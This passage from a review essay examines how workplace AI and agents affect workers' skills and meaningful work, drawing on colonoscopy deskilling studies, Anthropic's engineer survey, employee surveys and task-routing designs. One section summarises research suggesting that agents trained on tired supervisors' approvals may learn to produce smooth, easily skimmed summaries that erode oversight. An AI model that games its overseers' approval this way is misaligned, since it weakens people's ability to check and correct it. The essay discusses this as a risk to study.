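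This supports the premise that much of the time people save goes to overseeing agents. It is less clear that the new work is worse. Building a monitoring tool is varied and skilled, and Bankins and Formosa would probably call it "managing the machine". Reading agents' output for half the week sounds more like "minding the machine". The 6 to 1 ratio doesn't mean that agents did six sevenths of the work, because one person can run several agents at once and an agent may achieve much more or much less in an hour than a person does.

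Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than a comparison of keen users with reluctant ones, who may differ in other ways. But the study measured output such as code, sales and contracts, which is weak evidence of skill. An engineer who contributes 45 times as much code might be better or worse than before at writing it alone. Anthropic's 2025 study of its own engineers relied partly on what they said about their skills.

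### Finding growths without the AI

Colonoscopy provides a rare record of how people perform at work without AI. The doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened when doctors who had become used to this AI worked without it.

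The researchers studied four Polish centres, in Tychy, Wodzisław Śląski, Radom and Gorzów Wielkopolski, all of which introduced the AI in late 2021. From then on, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination. They compared examinations without AI from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

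Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the AI arrived (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. So the AI seemed to help compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but not compared with the doctors' results before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials of this technology may exaggerate its benefits because their control groups may consist of examinations by doctors who have started to rely on it.

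Detection fell at every centre, but by very different amounts. The later rates below come from subtracting the published counts:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, with it off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Centre 3 contributes a lot to the result. Without it, the rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be chance. The fall was also concentrated among the five women, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could also be chance. An unusually high rate often falls by itself, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the large drops at the best centres.

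There are several other explanations. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, for reasons that adjusting for age and sex would miss. The doctors may also have been tired or rushed, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that detection might vary with the season. The first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter.

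Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. If they stopped searching the whole screen because a box usually appears around anything suspicious, a reminder to search might be enough, whereas doctors who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma would need practice. The Polish data can't show which happened, because doctors would miss the same growths either way.

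Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, describe a more benign possibility called skill reallocation, in which people practise part of a task less once a tool does it reliably and pay more attention to other parts, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel lining. But the study doesn't show that the doctors got better at anything else. They found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination in both periods (0.062 and 0.063). This is some reassurance for patients, but such growths were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate change. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to the letters that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs proper trials.

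Later evidence has not confirmed the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

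| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for the mix of patients, neither group differed clearly from its starting level after the AI was removed. The experienced doctors are the better comparison with Poland. The margin of error for them includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, while in Poland the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. A moderate loss is therefore possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely, though the two studies counted different things. The result for the less experienced doctors is less reliable, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

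Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while theirs had stopped. They suggest that any deskilling may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. Another possible reason for the difference is that the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI. If they largely ignored it, they would not have come to rely on it.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study from a single centre in Japan, fits less well with the idea that the loss lasts only while people use the AI. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so examinations with and without AI ran side by side, as in Poland. Among 4,712 patients examined over three years, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept them, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. However,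 doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

These studies do not settle whether the AI made anyone worse at their work. The Polish result is a reason to test for lost skill, but the size of the effect should not be treated as typical. The system in that study only marks possible polyps, while the doctor does the whole examination. An agent that drafts a brief leaves a paralegal much less to practise on, so evidence that colonoscopists kept their skill would not show that paralegals will keep theirs. The trial of programmers learning a new library is closer to the paralegal's situation because the AI also left them less to practise on, but the trial lasted under an hour.

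### When fewer beginners are hired

None of the doctors in Poland was a beginner, and a study of people already employed can't include those who were never hired. The trainees in robotic surgery got little practice, but they did have a place in the hospital. A company that gives beginners' tasks to agents may stop hiring beginners altogether.

Wilmers and colleagues found a change in this direction at Anthropic. Junior technical positions have become a smaller share of the company's hiring, while the hours its agents work have grown rapidly. Hiring managers also put more emphasis than before on autonomy and judgement relative to technical knowledge and implementation. Claude now mostly does implementation, the work junior engineers traditionally start with.

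The junior share of hiring can fall even as the number of juniors hired rises. Suppose a growing company hires 100 technical staff one year, 30 of them junior, and 300 the next year, 60 of them junior. The share has fallen from 30% to 20%, but twice as many beginners have a chance to learn. The supply of future experts depends more on how many beginners are hired, and whether they get to do any of the work themselves, than on their share of hiring.

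The evidence that AI caused the change is suggestive at best. The two trends happened together, and the hiring managers' new priorities are what we would expect if agents had taken over the simpler work. But a young company that suddenly has a lot of money and urgent projects might prefer experienced people anyway, because it has no time to train anyone and can afford to hire from competitors. One firm's hiring isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. It would help to know whether junior hiring fell most in the teams that adopted agents first, and whether similar companies that adopted them later kept hiring beginners longer.

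Wilmers and colleagues think Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. But other employers can't all follow it in doing without beginners. A company that pays well can do so for years by recruiting engineers trained elsewhere, just as a law firm can hire paralegals who learned to draft at smaller practices. If the smaller practices buy the same agent and stop taking on beginners too, there will eventually be nobody to recruit.

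## What workers in AI-using organisations report

In August 2025, Anthropic asked its engineers whether they missed the work they had given to Claude, which figures on code and hiring don't show. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, long interviews with 53 of them, and an analysis of 200,000 transcripts of employees using Claude Code.

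Respondents said 59% of their work involved Claude, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them about 50% more productive. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Most still worked alongside Claude and checked its output.

### A boundary that kept moving

In the interviews, engineers said they gave Claude tasks that were boring, easy to check or of little consequence. They kept strategy for themselves, along with design decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organisation. Many described this boundary as a "moving target". One compared this shift to using Google Maps, at first only on unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and now on the daily commute.

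The transcripts come from February and August 2025, so they show how much changed in six months:

| | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of actions without human input (average) | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human messages per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Complexity of the task (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Share of use for building new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Share of use for designing or planning code | 1.0% | 9.9% |

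An action is a step such as editing a file or running a command. An engineer who checks in after 21 actions has fewer chances to shape how the code is written than one who checks in after 10. The interviews suggest that engineers made these changes themselves, one task at a time, as they came to trust Claude. This is close to what follows from the argument about reasonable handovers, although here the workers handed over the work.

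The rise in design and planning looks the most worrying, because design was the work engineers said they kept, but it doesn't necessarily mean they did less of it themselves. The figures are shares of Claude's use, so the design share would rise if engineers planned as much as ever by hand and also began asking Claude for a second opinion. "Design or planning" can also mean deciding how to arrange a few functions, which is a much smaller decision than what to build.

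### Work the engineers were glad to hand over

On average, respondents said they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. They also said that nobody would have done 27% of it without Claude, including building dashboards, running extra experiments and fixing minor annoyances, so Claude can't have taken that work away from anyone. Many engineers had also begun working outside their own specialism, which gave them more of what Hackman and Oldham call skill variety. One who normally wrote the parts of software that users don't see built a complex user interface that surprised the company's designers.

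The 44% figure also implies that respondents would have enjoyed about 56% of the work they did with Claude, since Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind these figures, contrasts work people would not have enjoyed with work they would have. Claude was involved in 59% of their work, so the work they would have enjoyed made up roughly a third of everything they did. Some of this was new work, but even if they would have enjoyed all of the new work, 29% of the assisted work, or about 17% of all their work, was work they would otherwise have done themselves and enjoyed.

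By this rough estimate, between a sixth and a third of these engineers' work consisted of tasks they would have done and enjoyed anyway, but now did with Claude. They hadn't necessarily lost these tasks, since most engineers were still steering and checking Claude's work, but they stood to lose them if they kept delegating more.

These percentages are all approximate because respondents chose from bands 20 points wide, such as 40–60%. If Anthropic used the middle of each band, the averages could be off by up to 10 points in either direction.

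The engineers also had a good deal of choice over which tasks they gave Claude. One said that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. If a firm's managers made that choice instead, the share of handed-over work that people disliked might well be lower than 44%.

Anthropic could not tell what people did with the time they saved. For most kinds of task, they spent a little less time and produced considerably more. A minority spent much more time than before, often because they had to clean up Claude's code or work out what it did. One person estimated that at least 70% of their job had shifted from writing code to reviewing and revising it.

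### The paradox of supervision

Engineers need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by using it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", and Bainbridge made essentially the same point about plant operators.

The engineers explained how the loss might happen. Someone who tracks down a difficult error by hand reads a lot of irrelevant documentation and code, and in the process learns how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the error, so an engineer who relies on it may not learn this. One engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall them in conversation, but now had to ask the AI.

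A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a talented junior might suggest. Only someone with experience would have seen the problem. Another engineer worried less about losing skills for their own sake than about no longer being able to use AI safely.

Others were not worried, for different reasons. One said they had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well, which a test could check. Another admitted to getting worse but expected the skills to come back if needed, as they did at AccComp after about two years of effort. A third thought getting rusty did not matter because coding would never return to how it was. This view addresses the worry about independent work better than the worry about supervision, because a person may need to understand code for as long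 as somebody has to approve it.

Some engineers occasionally solved a problem without Claude to maintain their skills. A senior engineer said that people who learned to code "the hard way" know what a right answer looks like, but a beginner would have to make a deliberate effort to learn this.

### Why engineers disagree about missing the craft

One engineer with 25 years of programming experience called the change "the end of an era for me", because feeling competent at programming was a core part of the job's satisfaction. Another found a day of prompting Claude much less fulfilling than putting on music and writing the code themselves. A colleague missed the flow state of reorganising code, but would gladly give it up to get so much more done. Another colleague had expected to feel scared or bored by now but was excited instead, having realised that they enjoyed the result of writing code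 rather than the writing itself.

Anthropic concludes that people's reactions seem to depend on which parts of software engineering they find most meaningful. That is plausible, and it means that experience is a poor predictor of who will mind losing work to AI, since an experienced engineer may care mainly about the product.

An engineer who says they have found that they care about results may have learned something true about themselves, or may have adjusted to a change they could not stop. Interviews can't distinguish between the two, because the engineer would say the same thing in either case. Offering engineers a project to code by hand and seeing who takes it would be more informative.

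Anthropic is open about the study's limits. It got 68 responses by posting the survey in internal chat channels and 64 by messaging 207 people directly, and it interviewed the first 53 who replied. People who were keen on Claude or had strong opinions were probably more likely to answer. The questionnaire begins by asking for the respondent's name, and Anthropic sells Claude, so staff may have praised it more than they would have in private. This possible bias is a reason to discount their enthusiasm somewhat and take their regret more seriously.

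The engineers' best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which later models have far surpassed. Anthropic said it expected to share more concrete workforce plans in 2026. By September 2026 Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code, so an engineer who kept the exciting parts for themselves in 2025 might have few left to write. Interviewing the same 53 people again would show whether this bothers them.

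### Colleagues who left

People who mind these changes enough may resign, and in October 2026 several news reports said that scientists and engineers were doing so. The reports drew on a survey in *Scientists and engineers leaving jobs that AI has changed "beyond recognition"*, a press release from SThree, a company that finds specialist staff for employers. Between 10 July and 1 September, YouGov surveyed 4,126 employees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics online in the UK, the Netherlands, Germany, the US and Japan.

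The release gives the results without the exact wording of the questions, which covered the past year and respondents' own organisations:

- 16% had seen colleagues leave after AI changed their work "beyond recognition".
- 14% had seen colleagues leave because AI had reduced their chances of progression.
- 13% had seen colleagues leave over unsustainable workloads linked to AI.
- 45% said their organisation had struggled to replace specialists who left.
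- 37% thought it was introducing technologies such as AI too quickly to consider the effect on people's roles.
- 32% said senior employees were doing work that juniors used to do.

The 16% is the share of respondents who saw somebody leave, so the true rate of departures could be very small. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees in 50 teams of 20, and one person resigns from each of eight teams. Only 0.8% of the staff have left, but 152 of the remaining 992, or about 15%, have seen a colleague leave. Respondents were also reporting someone else's motives, and a person who leaves for better pay may still complain about AI before leaving.

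The headline of Hale's TechRadar story, *A growing number of scientists, engineers and tech workers have seen colleagues leave* (2026), implies a trend, but SThree's release has no figure from an earlier year for comparison. SThree also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its chief executive says in the release that more movement gives businesses a chance to hire specialists who used to be hard to reach.

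Even so, the survey bears on whether firms are also harmed by what their employees lose. If specialists resign when their work changes and the firm can't replace them, it has a reason to leave them some of that work. But the 45% includes specialists who left for any reason, and a firm that never asks why people resigned may not link a vacancy to a handover of work six months earlier.

### Being asked less often

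Someone can also keep every task and find that colleagues no longer need them. *AI at Work* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a 12 November 2026 Harvard Business Review article by Zach Mercurio, a leadership researcher and adviser. A manager at a building materials company told Mercurio, "No one really asks me anything anymore." Colleagues asked Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, instead, and the manager had begun to wonder what the point of having a manager was.

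Mercurio calls what the manager had lost "mattering", the experience of feeling noticed, affirmed and needed. It differs from absorption in one's work, since people can be absorbed in something that nobody around them needs. None of Hackman and Oldham's five characteristics quite captures it. Task significance comes closest, but the manager's decisions might still affect as many people as before.

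SmarterArticles cites a survey of just over 1,000 full-time US desk workers by BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab. For quick information, 83% reported that AI now substitutes for a colleague, and 37% reported this for routine chats or check-ins. About 20% said they habitually go to AI instead of colleagues, and 49% said teammates come to them less often because the teammates ask AI first.

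The last two figures could both be right, because one person who stops asking questions may affect several colleagues. But respondents can see only that fewer people come to them and have to guess why. A reorganisation or more days working from home could have the same effect. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports another survey, in which 38% of respondents said newer workers have fewer natural opportunities to build relationships. That survey includes a warning that its findings do not establish that AI weakens relationships at work.

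In Anthropic's interviews, one employee said that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. Another depended on their team 80% less, but still took the remaining 20% to colleagues and considered it crucial. About half of the interviewees reported no change in how they worked with others. Some were relieved not to take up colleagues' time, and others missed being asked. One senior engineer found it sad that juniors came with fewer questions, but accepted that they were getting better answers and learning faster. Some people would consider it an improvement if a colleague who used to get ten questions a week now got only the two hardest.

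BetterUp's *The case for conditions* (2026) uses data from more than 92,200 of the company's members. Between September 2024 and March 2026, their sense of mattering fell faster than their productivity or their ability to build relationships. BetterUp plots these scores on an axis that runs only from 48 to 50, so a small decline looks steep. The chart also doesn't separate people who use AI from people who don't. BetterUp suggests that employees feel less valued when a company invests in AI while cutting staff, which could happen even if nobody's tasks had changed. BetterUp sells coaching, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that employers should invest more in their people.

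### Workers who say AI has improved their work

Segal and Rachitsky (2026) describe half of the technology workers they surveyed for *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* as feeling more capable, confident and excited than at any other time in their careers, and the other half as feeling shaken and less sure of their value.

Huxiu's *科技从业者情绪调查* (2026), a Chinese summary of the survey, reports that 97.2% of about 6,000 respondents said AI had improved their abilities, nearly half by a lot. Asked how AI had affected their professional identity, nearly 50% said it had amplified what they could do. Another 27% said it was redefining their role, 14% felt their footing had become unstable, 5% felt diminished, and 3% saw no change.

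Those answers look more positive than an even split. People who felt amplified outnumbered the 19% who chose a clearly negative answer by more than two to one, and a redefined role may be a more interesting one. Respondents also described their mood more positively than negatively, with 41% energised and enjoying the creative possibilities, 35% having mixed feelings, and 24% disoriented or resentful. For many respondents, AI seems to have added to the work they value. Anthropic's engineers gave similar reasons for their enthusiasm, such as being able to try several ideas at once or start on problems they would have put off.

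In the same survey, the share of workers with at least moderate burnout rose from 44.7% in 2025 to 54.7% in 2026, and optimism about their careers fell from 54.8% to 48.7%. Their greatest fear was having to do more work for the same pay, ahead of losing their jobs. Many said AI had increased the speed and volume of their output without improving its quality. Based on the earlier argument, we would expect this when an employer turns saved time into a higher quota, though people can still enjoy their work more while having too much of it.

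Workers' experience of AI seems to depend heavily on their job title. Founders and people at small companies were doing best, while designers and researchers were the most anxious. Merchant (2026), in *Why office workers are turning against AI*, discusses an analysis of Glassdoor employee reviews in which directors and other leaders wrote about AI most positively. Sales managers were positive by about two to one, and software engineers also leaned positive, but insurance claims adjusters were very hostile. Merchant thinks the difference is due to power. A founder can choose what to give an agent, but a claims adjuster probably can't. Claims adjusters may also just have worse tools, and the reviews alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

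Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) found that 86% of AI users said they treat its output as a starting point and stay responsible for the thinking. If they do, they have kept much of the judgement that makes work meaningful on the Kantian accounts. They also named quality control of AI output as the human skill most likely to grow in importance, with 50% choosing it. Someone like Maya, who is responsible for every slogan but writes none of them, could give both answers.

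### How selection and self-report affect the results

Microsoft's survey left out anyone who said they never use AI for work. This was sensible because such people can't describe how they use it, but it also excluded those who had tried it, disliked it and stopped. The satisfaction of current users therefore can't predict how other employees would feel if their employer required them to use AI.

The mix of seniority levels in a sample can also distort an average. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) covers 11,749 white-collar workers in 14 countries and regions, about a third each leaders, managers and employees without managerial duties. Few companies have as many leaders as non-managerial employees, so if leaders like AI more, as the Glassdoor reviews suggest, a simple average of such a sample would overstate how much most employees like it. Reporting results separately for each group avoids this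 problem.

People with strong feelings are also more likely to answer voluntary surveys and post online reviews. This could exaggerate both enthusiasm and resentment, and make a workforce look more divided than it is.

People know whether they enjoy a task but can only estimate how much time AI saves them, so a statement such as "I miss writing code" deserves more trust than "I have gained a day a week". Managers in BetterUp's survey estimated that AI saves them about six hours a week, while workers in Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues' *The Work AI Index 2026* estimated 11. The groups differ, but nobody timed the savings in either case. Anthropic cites research by METR in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI sped them up.

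Departures are the hardest problem to correct, because an employer surveys only current employees. Suppose 30 of a firm's 100 employees dislike what agents have done to their jobs. Ten of them resign, and the firm replaces them with people who like working with agents. The share of unhappy employees in the firm's next survey falls from 30% to 20%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

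## Agents and workflows designed to leave people valued work

The firm in the last example might have kept some of its unhappy employees by giving them back part of their work while still using agents. Researchers have proposed many agents and workflows designed to leave people more to do, but they have tested few of them for their effect on people's skills, and even fewer for whether people find the work worth doing.

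### Choosing how much to automate at each stage

A firm can automate one part of a task heavily and leave another part alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. The designer chooses a level of automation for each stage. At the decision stage, for example, a system at a low level offers the person several options. At a higher level it picks one and goes ahead unless the person vetoes it, and at the highest level it decides alone.

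For the paralegal's briefs, the right design depends on which part of the work she values:

| Stage | In a brief | If she values the argument | If she values the writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Finding statutes and decisions | Agent | Agent |
| Analysing it | Working out which ones help the client | Agent suggests, she judges | Agent |
| Deciding | Choosing the argument | She does it alone | Agent offers three options |
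| Carrying it out | Writing the text | Agent | She does it alone |

Parasuraman and colleagues would compare such designs first by their effects on people, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. Their criteria don't include whether anyone would miss doing the work, so a firm that cared about this would have to add it.

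In laboratory simulations, more automation has generally improved routine results but left people worse at taking over when it failed. This harm seems most likely when a system chooses the action as well as analysing the information, which is a reason to let the paralegal choose the argument. However, Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree that the field should move from artificial situations to real workplaces, where operators may not behave as laboratory models predict. The simulations also can't show whether someone still has a skill after five years, or enjoyed using it.

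Dividing a task by stages takes extra time because people have to check the agent's work at each handover. In the earlier example of a three-step report, letting the employee choose the argument took 25 minutes longer than letting the agent do everything.

Ranjit and colleagues suggest similar controls for everyday software. A writing tool could label its stages "brainstorm", "structure" and "polish", and let people switch the AI on or off for each. It could leave creative fields empty until the person has made a rough sketch. People could also tick a box saying "I want to do this part myself", which would limit the AI to offering suggestions or pointing out problems. For client meetings, the AI could prepare a case summary and then take notes silently, so the person still handles the conversation.

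Ranjit and colleagues present these ideas as research questions and have not tested them. The experiments on ownership give some indirect support for sketching first, since writing the first version seemed to protect people's sense that the work was theirs. They give less support for another suggestion, letting people accept or reject the AI's text in small pieces. People who could do this sentence by sentence still reported a loss of ownership.

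### Sending some tasks to people on purpose

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, is about systems that assign tasks to both agents and people. The paper suggests that such a system should occasionally give a person a task that would otherwise go to an agent, purely to maintain the person's skill. It describes the resulting losses as "minor inefficiencies", but does not estimate how many of these tasks people would need or how much output a firm would lose.

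Some tasks make better practice than others. The model in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) distinguishes repeated tasks, such as simple arithmetic, from training tasks, which are more likely to improve a worker's skill. In the model, skilled workers can sometimes solve new problems that AI cannot, which makes the training worthwhile. A firm that sent its paralegal a random tenth of its documents would mostly send her routine letters, which are less useful as practice.

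Some regulators already require a minimum amount of practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days.

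Some evidence suggests that such practice helps. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. This is a correlation, and pilots who are already good at flying by hand may do it more often. Encouraging practice without measuring it may achieve little. US regulators encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often, but a government audit in 2016 found that the regulators were not well placed to know how often pilots did so.

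### Routing work by what a junior needs to learn

Junior staff might only watch an agent do the tasks they need to learn from. To prevent this, *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a routing system that would track each junior's progress and assign them tasks at the limit of what they can do. An agent would help at first, for instance with a template, and withdraw the help as the junior improved.

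Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law firm's router estimates the chance that a junior paralegal could produce an acceptable document by herself. It then follows this rule:

- Below 30%, the agent drafts the document and a lawyer checks it.
- From 30% to 60%, she drafts it from the agent's outline.
- From 60% to 85%, she drafts it alone.
- Above 85%, the agent drafts nine in ten and she checks them. She drafts the tenth to stay in practice.

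| Document | Number per week | Her chance in January | What happens in January | Her chance in June | What happens in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client letter | 10 | 95% | Agent drafts nine in ten | 95% | Agent drafts nine in ten |
| Affidavit | 4 | 70% | She drafts alone | 90% | Agent drafts nine in ten |
| Short brief | 2 | 45% | She drafts from an outline | 70% | She drafts alone |
| Appeal brief | 1 | 10% | Agent drafts all | 35% | She drafts from an outline |

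Suppose a letter takes her an hour to write, an affidavit two hours and a short brief four, and checking the agent's version takes a quarter as long. In January she spends 3.25 hours a week on letters, 8 on affidavits and 8 on short briefs, or 19.25 in total. If the agent drafted all of these documents and she only checked them, she would need 6.5 hours. Her training therefore takes an extra 12.75 hours a week, and a lawyer also has to send back about one affidavit a week.

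In return, she is drafting short briefs alone by June and has started on appeals. But the rule takes most of the affidavits away from her just as she becomes good at them. This makes sense if the aim is to teach her as much as possible. If she has come to enjoy writing affidavits, though, the router has removed valued work, and will do so again whenever she masters something. The firm could let her mark affidavits as work she wants to keep, which would take another 5.4 hours a week.

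The router's estimates would also be rough. If it based them on her last 20 affidavits, it could easily estimate a true success rate of 70% as 60% or 80%. It would have to estimate her chance of success at appeal briefs from her other work, because she doesn't draft any until that estimate reaches 30%.

Being managed by such a system could be unpleasant in itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* refers to research linking software that assigns tasks in ride-hailing and logistics to stress and worse jobs. A junior who never knows why she got a particular brief may learn a lot and still feel she has no say in her work.

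The paper reports no trial of its proposal. *Managing the Human Fallback* reports that simpler rules are already in use. Some institutions require people to handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI, and Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. A law firm could copy either rule without building a router, though that paper doesn't report how well the rules work.

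### Why overseeing agents may wear people down

Most of the employees in these examples spend part of their week overseeing agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents gradually damages the abilities people need to do it well.

They argue that someone has to supervise an agent as it works, because it is difficult to test in advance everything it might do. The supervisor has to follow the agent's reasoning, plans and use of tools, which appear faster than anyone can review them, while also trying to get their own work done. After enough requests for permission, supervisors stop reading them closely. They also lose practice at the underlying task, as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

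Mitchell and colleagues add a problem that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers can train agents on people's approvals. If a tired supervisor approves whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make supervisors even less careful. The paper presents this loop as possible but does not show that it has happened.

The phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" combines two causes of harm. Supervising can tire people, but they probably lose skill mainly because it replaces practice. Someone who approves an agent's drafts all morning and writes her own all afternoon may be tired by noon, but she has no obvious reason to forget how to write. Breaks would help with tiredness but would not preserve a skill that people had stopped using. Much of the paper's evidence is indirect, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people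 who used AI to write essays.

### Forming a view before seeing the agent's

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen remedies, drawn mostly from research on automation and interface design. One is to have people record their own view before they see the AI's answer, so that it does not influence them. The paralegal might write three sentences on what the brief should argue before opening the agent's draft. She would keep practising the judgement she needs to check the agent's work, and might also keep the part of the work she enjoys.

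This practice can improve the result too. Suppose the agent misses the best argument in 10% of briefs, and she would miss it in 20%. If she reads the draft first and accepts whatever it argues, the firm misses it in 10% of briefs. If she forms her own view first, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it in only 2%. The real gain would be smaller, because both are likely to miss the argument in a difficult case, and she might wrongly abandon her own idea when she sees the agent's. But the practice takes ten minutes a brief, so it could easily be worth the time.

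*Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly suggests asking experts to explain their judgement in detail or list the ways it could go wrong. This would keep them thinking, but if they had already seen the agent's answer, they might just find reasons to agree with it.

Another remedy lets people decide whether and when to see the AI's output. It requires almost no resources and gives them more freedom, but people in a hurry will usually look. In the fractions experiment, the few who ignored the AI were probably the most able or motivated to begin with, so an optional delay may protect the people who need it least.

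The research behind both remedies is mainly about whether people copy an AI's mistakes. It is useful to a firm worried about errors, but it doesn't show that either remedy helps people keep their skills for longer or find their jobs more meaningful.

### Unaided practice and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, which is the most direct remedy for lost skill. *AI as Teammate* gives a reason why the loss may be easy to monitor. People who once had a skill have earlier results, so retesting them shows any decline. A monthly brief written without AI could therefore serve as both practice and a test.

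A firm can't safely wait for the agent to fail before retraining everyone. Gan and Gan calculate that if training takes four periods to have an effect and people lose 10% of their skill each period, a firm must start with 37% more skill than it needs.

The practice can be simulated. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. It is less clear whether exercises can reproduce the variety of cases in ordinary work, and a firm would have to find out for each task.

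Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. The coal mines provide some evidence for rotating between tasks, since the team that did so had less absence than the team next to it that did not. The evidence for alternating with and without AI is less encouraging. The Polish colonoscopists did something close to this, and their results give no reason to think it protected their skill. In the office-writing experiment, people who returned to working without AI also reported more boredom. The paralegal might keep her skill by drafting unaided in alternate weeks, but enjoy those weeks less than she used to.

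### Objections to designing around the overseer

Critics say people might adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. This shows that adaptation may be harder than before, but not how large the harm will be. The colonoscopy studies after the Polish one found no clear lasting decline, so the critics may be right about some tasks.

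Another objection is that better explanations and records of what agents do would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that people rarely study explanations closely and that judging them requires abilities that people are losing. This reply is convincing, and AccComp's accountants are an example of what it describes.

The most important objection for valued work is that agents will become so well aligned with people's intentions that nobody will need to oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that safety rules require human oversight now. They also doubt that training agents on people's preferences can solve the problem, because people prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when these make them less careful. That is a good reason to keep overseers capable today. But the argument that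 people should keep practising so that they can supervise agents weakens as agents need less supervision, even though a paralegal who values drafting would value it just as much if the agent never made another mistake.

### When practice has no other purpose

Even while agents still fail, a firm may have little reason to keep people in practice. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses an automated checker alongside its staff and weighs the cost of their practice against the cost of errors. The better the checker, the less an extra unit of human skill adds while it is working, so the organisation may cut practice. Their numerical illustration compares two checkers:

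| | Less informative checker | More informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The organisation with the better checker keeps no routine practice, because it foresees the loss of skill but decides that preventing it would cost too much. Keeping enough skill to detect at least half the errors during any failure would raise its costs by about 15%. It could also detect 50.6% of errors with no extra skill by accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%. These numbers come from a model, but they suggest that an employer interested only in catching errors may have cheaper options than giving people more of the work.

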